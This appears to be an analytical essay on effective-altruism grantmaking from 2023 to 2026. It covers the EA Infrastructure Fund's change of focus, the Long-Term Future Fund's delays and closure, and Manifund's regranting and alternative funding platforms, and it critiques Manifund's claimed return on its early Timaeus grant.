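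Parikh proposed to concentrate the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) on what he called principles-first EA. The fund would support research comparing different causes, communities of people trying to do as much good as possible without committing to one cause, and tools to help them reason. Groups devoted to a single cause, such as AI safety or animal welfare, would have to apply elsewhere. The plan was to phase out the old EAIF in early 2024, partly through exit grants, and to try the new version for three months from April.

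Parikh then sorted twelve of October's fifteen fictional grants by the new rules. Seven were in scope, two were unclear and three were out of scope. One of those three was the biology student's think-tank course, which had been in the $100,000 tier two months earlier. A donor who gave to the EAIF in October because of that example would have been paying for a kind of grant the fund was about to drop.

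The commenter Jason worried that projects supporting global health charities would have nowhere to apply for funding, because EA Funds' Global Health and Development Fund was not accepting applications. He suggested phasing out their funding more slowly. Zhang agreed that this was the most important short-term problem but doubted that the health fund's donors wanted to pay for such indirect work. Parikh was not sure that funding it was better than giving to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a research group that looks for the most cost-effective ones.

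The change of focus can explain only part of the decline, because Parikh and Zhang announced it about six months into the nine-and-a-half-month period. Staffing was a problem throughout. Harri Besceli, who joined later as a fund manager, wrote that in February 2024 the only people working at the EAIF were Parikh and Tom Barnes. Parikh was also running EA Funds and was interim chair of both funds. The managers approved about $16,000 for a doctor who wanted to start a new organisation, though they had not had time to check some details of the plan.

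### Delays at the LTFF

Applications to the LTFF rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and grants rose from 34 to 263. Most managers worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and several left to concentrate on those jobs.

When stepping down as chair, Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame for the resulting delays. At Bergal's urging, the LTFF had replaced its three yearly rounds with rolling applications, which brought in good projects that other funders missed. The change also left part-timers to keep track of hundreds of separate deadlines. FTX's collapse then increased the number of applications and made each decision harder. Discussion among the managers dwindled, and Bergal wrote that the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". The fund had also temporarily stopped publishing detailed payout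 reports to save effort.

From January 2022 to April 2023, the median response took 29 days. Bergal put the mean at 54 days across the fund's whole history, so a minority of applicants waited far longer than the median. Zhang gave similar figures in September and called them "obviously very bad".

The lack of money made the delays worse. Managers held on to applications that would have met the old bar, in case donations arrived, and tried to interest other funders in them. Zhang also put fundraising ahead of replying to applicants.

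Ryan Carey, a commenter in the question session, called the problem severe. The website still promised an answer within eight weeks, but Carey believed applicants could wait weeks past the fund's deadlines and have to send several emails to find out what was happening. A two-month average included many easy decisions, so the hard ones presumably took longer. Carey accepted that the field needed an alternative to Open Philanthropy, but wondered whether it should look for one elsewhere if the LTFF couldn't manage the basics.

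Zhang thought this complaint was very fair, but Parikh disagreed. Parikh had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other funders, and pointed out that the LTFF had evaluated more than 1,000 applications with mostly part-time staff. A commenter with long experience of charity fundraising guessed that 80% of foundations take longer than two months.

Habryka blamed the fund's slowness on a roughly fivefold increase in application volume over one or two years, most of it recent. But monthly applications had risen from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, about two and a half times. Another commenter, Rebecca, replied that a surge lasting that long is no longer temporary, and that the fund should have adapted. Carey was right on the narrower point about broken promises, and both managers agreed that the fund should have given applicants more accurate expectations. It is harder to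 judge how slow the fund was compared with other funders, because Parikh had no comparable figures for them.

The EAIF was not dramatically faster, even though it had far fewer applications. Between June 2023 and March 2024, its median response time was 27 days and its mean was 42 days.

### What happened to the EAIF

The EA Infrastructure Fund had $3.3 million available by November 2024 and expected to grant only about $1.4 million that year, according to its *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (2024). It told donors that extra money would not change its immediate decisions and that the LTFF needed donations more. Yet its bar for grants was higher than in previous years, and it would probably have rejected some projects it had once supported, so the bar no longer depended on how much money the fund had.

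The fund had mostly waited for applications. Jamie Harris, another new manager, had met people with promising projects who didn't know they could apply. Harris invited requests of more than $500,000 and said decisions now typically took six weeks or less.

The EA Infrastructure Fund's *EAIF is now more funding constrained*, from May 2025, reports that less than a week of full-time work on outreach had brought in projects worth funding. The managers contacted promising people, wrote a forum post and ran a workshop. One result was a $280,265 grant to Ark Philanthropy, a start-up that advises very wealthy donors. Its founder said the outreach had persuaded her to apply. New applicants also came because Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting some areas, and one organisation looking for replacement funding received $393,510. It is hard to tell how much each source contributed, but the outreach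 suggests that more staff effort in 2024 would have found good uses for the unspent money.

Besceli (2025), in *Marginal funding at EAIF*, expected the fund to grant $2.8 million in 2025, twice as much as the year before. It would need another $1.9 million in donations to keep up that pace in 2026. In April 2026, EA Funds was looking for a full-time head for the EAIF, who would decide what the fund should focus on.

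### What happened to the LTFF

By March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's funding bar was back to around its early-2023 level. Delays remained a concern, and for early 2025 the fund tried going back to fixed rounds, with decisions six weeks after the deadline, hoping to make better use of its evaluators' limited time. The fund also thought there were now many more good projects, while money for many of them had become scarcer and less flexible.

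EA Funds then merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and the EA Forum. EA Funds had two full-time employees when *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (Caleb, Zach and Oscar) announced the plan. It paused processing new grants for June and July while the merger went through (EA Funds, 2025). Managers could still evaluate applications, but most successful applicants had to wait until August for their money.

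Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, concluded that some applicants had waited too long and that each fund needed a full-time leader. His main example was EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, which raised its annual income from about $3 million to $10 million in just over a year after its chair went full-time.

Parikh disagreed. The LTFF had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations, because he thought they were better judges of what deserved support than full-time grantmakers were. Both may be right, since Watine's example is about raising money and planning, while Parikh's argument is about choosing grants. The part-time model still caused delays for applicants.

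The LTFF closed in August 2026. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that other funders now made many small AI safety grants and that the managers had found more valuable things to do. Some of the grants he liked best, such as those to individuals and companies, also carried legal or reputational risks for CEA. Lack of money was not among the reasons, and the fund still had about $3.7 million. The managers kept control of $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects. The rest went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched with a full-time head.

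## Did Manifund and other new funding platforms fill the gap?

Applicants whom the LTFF kept waiting in 2023 had some new places to apply. One was Manifund, which used regranting. A donor gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets, and each regrantor decides alone what to fund.

The FTX Future Fund had tried regranting on a much larger scale before it collapsed. It started with 21 regrantors, according to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), and soon had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff screened the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. By mid-June 2022, the fund reported, regrantors had awarded about $31 million in 168 grants, including $11 million for AI. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. The fund thought it would have missed most of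 these opportunities otherwise, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as its open call for applications.

### How a Manifund grant worked

Manifund is the charitable arm of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. In May 2023 it met an anonymous donor who had liked the Future Fund's programme and wanted to fund a similar one. The donor put up $1.5 million and nominated five regrantors, who could spend up to about $400,000 each. One of them was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

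That summer Jesse Hoogland posted a proposal on Manifund. Hoogland's team wanted six months of funding to study how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, an approach they called developmental interpretability. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland and so knew things about the team that were not in the proposal. He gave $100,000 and published his reasons on the site. Three other regrantors also contributed, and the total reached $143,200.

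Before paying out, Manifund's staff check that a grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. They then credit the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund said in its July launch post that it expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient.

Manifund's regrantors were volunteers, and it published their names, their grants and their reasons, whereas the Future Fund had paid its regrantors and kept their names private. Anyone could add money to a regrantor's budget or give directly to a project. Manifund launched with 14 regrantors, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and several AI safety nonprofits. It chose the regrantors with smaller budgets, of about $50,000, and funded those budgets mainly from a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant.

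### How much money it added

Manifund planned to give away about $2 million in the second half of 2023, a third of what the LTFF wanted to spend in six months. It was also about twice the $992,870 that the LTFF had in reserve, according to Bergal and colleagues.

The money also went out more slowly than Manifund had hoped. In *What we're funding (week 1)*, co-founder Austin Chen (2023) reported only about $70,000 in commitments after the first week. He guessed that regrantors were busy, that writing up grants took time, and that some were waiting to see whether others would pay first. Over the next few weeks Manifund committed more than $600,000, about half of it to Apollo Research, a new organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023) still listed only about $0.8 million committed of the $2.4 million it had raised.

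Manifund granted much of the remaining money in the last weeks of December, when regrantors hurried to use up their budgets. They recommended more grants than it could fund, so it turned down two that it would normally have approved. Manifund acknowledged in its review of 2023 that the best opportunities were unlikely to have all appeared at the end of the year. Most of the $2 million came too late for someone who needed a stipend in August, when the LTFF was shortest of money.

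Manifund gave 54 projects about $2.01 million in 2023, an average of $37,000 each. That is almost the same as the LTFF's average, but Apollo, the MATS training programme and a set of research projects led by Ethan Perez received nearly half of the money. The other 51 projects averaged about $21,000.

Independent donors gave only $95,000, mostly to particular projects rather than to regrantors' budgets. Manifund also asked Open Philanthropy for $5 million and did not get it. The programme therefore depended on one anonymous donor. Because nobody outside Manifund knows who that is, it is hard to say whether the $1.5 million would have gone to AI safety anyway.

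### Lightspeed Grants, the Nonlinear Network and GiveWiki

Lightspeed Grants moved far more money than Manifund. Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, ran it, and Jaan Tallinn was the main funder. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone promised a budget of $5 million, an application that took an hour or two, and an answer within 60 days. Applicants with urgent needs could ask for an answer within 14 days from a separate group of evaluators, who could approve grants on their own.

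In the main round, funders divided their money among about five evaluators, who each estimated how much good a project would do at different levels of funding. A program then removed the overlaps. If four evaluators each assigned $1,000 to the same project, it got $1,000 in total and each of them got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The program repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. This was meant to stop funders from paying twice for the same thing, or from each holding back because they expected someone else to pay.

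Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, nearly twice its announced budget, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). The grants ranged from $1,000 to almost $500,000, and many went to individual researchers of the kind the LTFF supported. The LTFF got about $198,000. But Tallinn was already one of the field's largest donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he also paid for, took Lightspeed's grants into account when it set its own. Excluding Lightspeed's grants, that fund's round came in at the low end of its forecast, so some of the $9.62 million might have reached the field anyway through that fund.

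The other two platforms had no grant budgets of their own. Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, had set up an emergency fund after FTX collapsed and shared the applications with about 30 other donors, who together gave roughly $500,000. In spring 2023 it expanded this approach into the Nonlinear Network, which sent each application to about 50 donors. Nonlinear argued that applicants often gave up after one rejection because they knew of only one or two funders. In a later round, Nonlinear's *Apply to >30 AI safety funders* stressed that Nonlinear made no funding decisions and only helped applicants and funders find each other. The network's reviewers also helped Manifund by giving feedback on a project that two regrantors then funded with $30,000.

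AI Safety Impact Markets, later renamed GiveWiki, tried to identify donors worth following. Donors registered their past gifts, and evaluators later judged how the projects had turned out. Donors who had backed successful projects early got higher scores, and the site gave their choices more weight in its recommendations. About 50 donors with combined budgets of $614,401 said they wanted to use the recommendations, but GiveWiki expected that it would probably shift less than 10% of that money. By December the site covered 220 donors and 88 projects (Drescher, 2023, *The GiveWiki’s Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season*).

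| Platform | Who decided | Money moved | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Individual regrantors | $2.01 million in grants in 2023 | Mostly one anonymous donor |
| Lightspeed Grants | About five evaluators and the funders | $9.62 million recommended | Mostly Tallinn |
| Nonlinear Network | Each donor | Unknown | About 50 existing donors |
| GiveWiki | Each donor, guided by a ranking | Probably under $61,000 | About 50 existing donors |

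### Arguments for and against regranting

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with a $50,000 Manifund budget, thought the platform could outdo EA Funds by being far better at software and operations (Sempere, 2023, *Quick thoughts on Manifund’s application to Open Philanthropy*). Manifund's work for EA Funds gives this some support, as it took under two weeks to build a website where applicants could check their status. But the LTFF was slow mainly because part-time managers had too many applications, and software does little about that. Sempere also hoped Manifund would avoid grantmakers who were already extremely busy, yet its donor had chosen five people who, by Manifund's own account, mostly were. Hubinger, with nine grants, was the exception.

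Sempere also suggested weighing the value of Manifund's grants against the resources it used, especially the engineering time Chen could have spent elsewhere, and comparing its 2023 grants with those of the other funders. These comparisons would be a better test of Manifund than anything it has since published about itself.

Regrantors are also supposed to know about people a central fund would miss. Akash, who compiled *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, had heard people say that the LTFF would have made many of the FTX regrants anyway. He replied that many of the recipients would never have thought to apply. Similarly, three of Joel Becker's eight grants at Manifund went to people who asked for money only because of him. But in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote that a large professional network had mattered much less than he expected, and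 that only one grant came from asking contacts for suggestions. He worried that regrantors run out of good ideas faster than a central fund does, which makes their first few grants look unusually strong.

Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy raised a more serious problem in the same Facebook discussion. She thought a substantial fraction of the longtermist applications that funders rejected would do harm, and that applicants who tried enough funders would eventually get a yes. Kat Woods of Nonlinear replied that the donors were giving anyway, that big funders make mistakes too, and that a shared channel would let funders warn one another. A commenter doubted that they would, since a funder can reject an application quickly without learning enough to call it harmful, and has little to gain from saying so in front of others. Manifund screens its grants, which partly answers Zabel's worry, but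 its checks are not an independent judgment of a project's merits.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because a regrantor's useful private knowledge often comes from working with the recipient, as Hubinger's did. Manifund's own staff drew early criticism. Chen and Rachel Weinberg, who are married and were its only two employees, each had a $50,000 budget, and an anonymous commenter on the launch post asked what qualified Weinberg for one. Chen said they needed to make real grants to build a good site, and that the main donor knew about the arrangement. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad. Another commenter suggested that $10,000 would have taught them as much. Chen objected that this would pay for only one grant, which isn't very convincing, since his own grants that month included two of $500 and one of $2,500.

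In a later, larger case, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used $250,000 of his budget for a publication run by his own organisation. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) called this a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, because a donor who admired the centre could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the criticism, saying the publication was only a couple of weeks old. Outsiders could debate the grant because Manifund publishes its grants.

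### How the 2023 grants turned out

In 2026, while raising money for its next round, Manifund listed its best early grants. Becker had given Rob Long, an AI consciousness researcher, $7,200 for five weeks of work. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the possible welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Chen gave Neuronpedia its first funding, $2,500, when it was a game about interpreting AI models. It now provides research tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use.

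Apollo Research received $335,000 and has grown from eight people to around forty. Manifund admits this success is less impressive because Apollo had already raised about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Its main example is Hoogland's project, which became an organisation called Timaeus and later merged into Resolution. Resolution then won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what its 2023 money would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 that year. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times as much. The $143,000 from its regrantors would therefore have become

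$143,000 × (0.20 × $160 million) / $599,700 ≈ $7.6 million,

more than the $5.2 million that Manifund has put into regranting since 2023.

The 20% is a guess, though not an unreasonably high one, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Any figure above about 14% would put the stake above the $5.2 million regranting budget. The bigger problem is that not all of the grant is guaranteed. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that only $108 million is certain and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the guaranteed part, the stake is about $5.15 million, slightly less than the regranting budget.

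Manifund's start-up comparison also mistakenly ignores dilution. It assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its imaginary shares every year. Timaeus's valuation would then rise 53-fold, but each new sale would shrink the earlier investors' share. If Timaeus sold 20% a year, three more rounds would leave the 2023 investors with about half (0.8³) of their original share. Their stake would be worth $3.9 million, or $2.6 million if only the guaranteed money counts.

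Even a corrected figure would not measure how much good the grant did. An investor can sell shares in a successful company, but Resolution's $160 million is money it has yet to spend on research, and the result of the calculation would be the same if that research failed. The calculation also attributes everything that came later to early donors, including what did not depend on them. By Manifund's method, the $455,400 that Tallinn gave Timaeus in 2023 through Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would be worth about $24 million.

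Manifund's regrantors probably helped Timaeus start sooner. Hoogland said their money let the team begin months earlier and that the public support helped it raise more. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found the other funding regardless. A few months' head start for a good research group may well be worth $143,000, but that is a much smaller claim than a 53-fold return.

Manifund's staff picked these successes in hindsight, with help from an AI model that ranked the grants. Hindsight selection matters less for the Timaeus claim, because Manifund compared that one grant with the cost of the whole programme, failures included. But one very large success among dozens of grants can't show whether the regrantors were skilled or lucky. Richardson's 2025 review is more balanced, as it discusses three grants that fitted the programme badly alongside three good ones. The bad fits were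 all grants of $100,000 or more to established organisations.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Manifund has since tried to steer regrantors towards small, early grants. For 2025 it looked for regrantors who could spare at least five hours a month, and Manifund (2025) said it could pay a recipient less than a week after a recommendation. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million that year, about as much as Manifund had granted in 2023.

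For 2026, Manifund wants at least another $2 million, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each and extra money for those who do well. Its target is $5 million, which would pay for 15 proven regrantors starting with $200,000 each and 20 others starting with $50,000 each. It also plans to ask regrantors who work at AI companies, many of whom now have money to give, to cover part of their own budgets.
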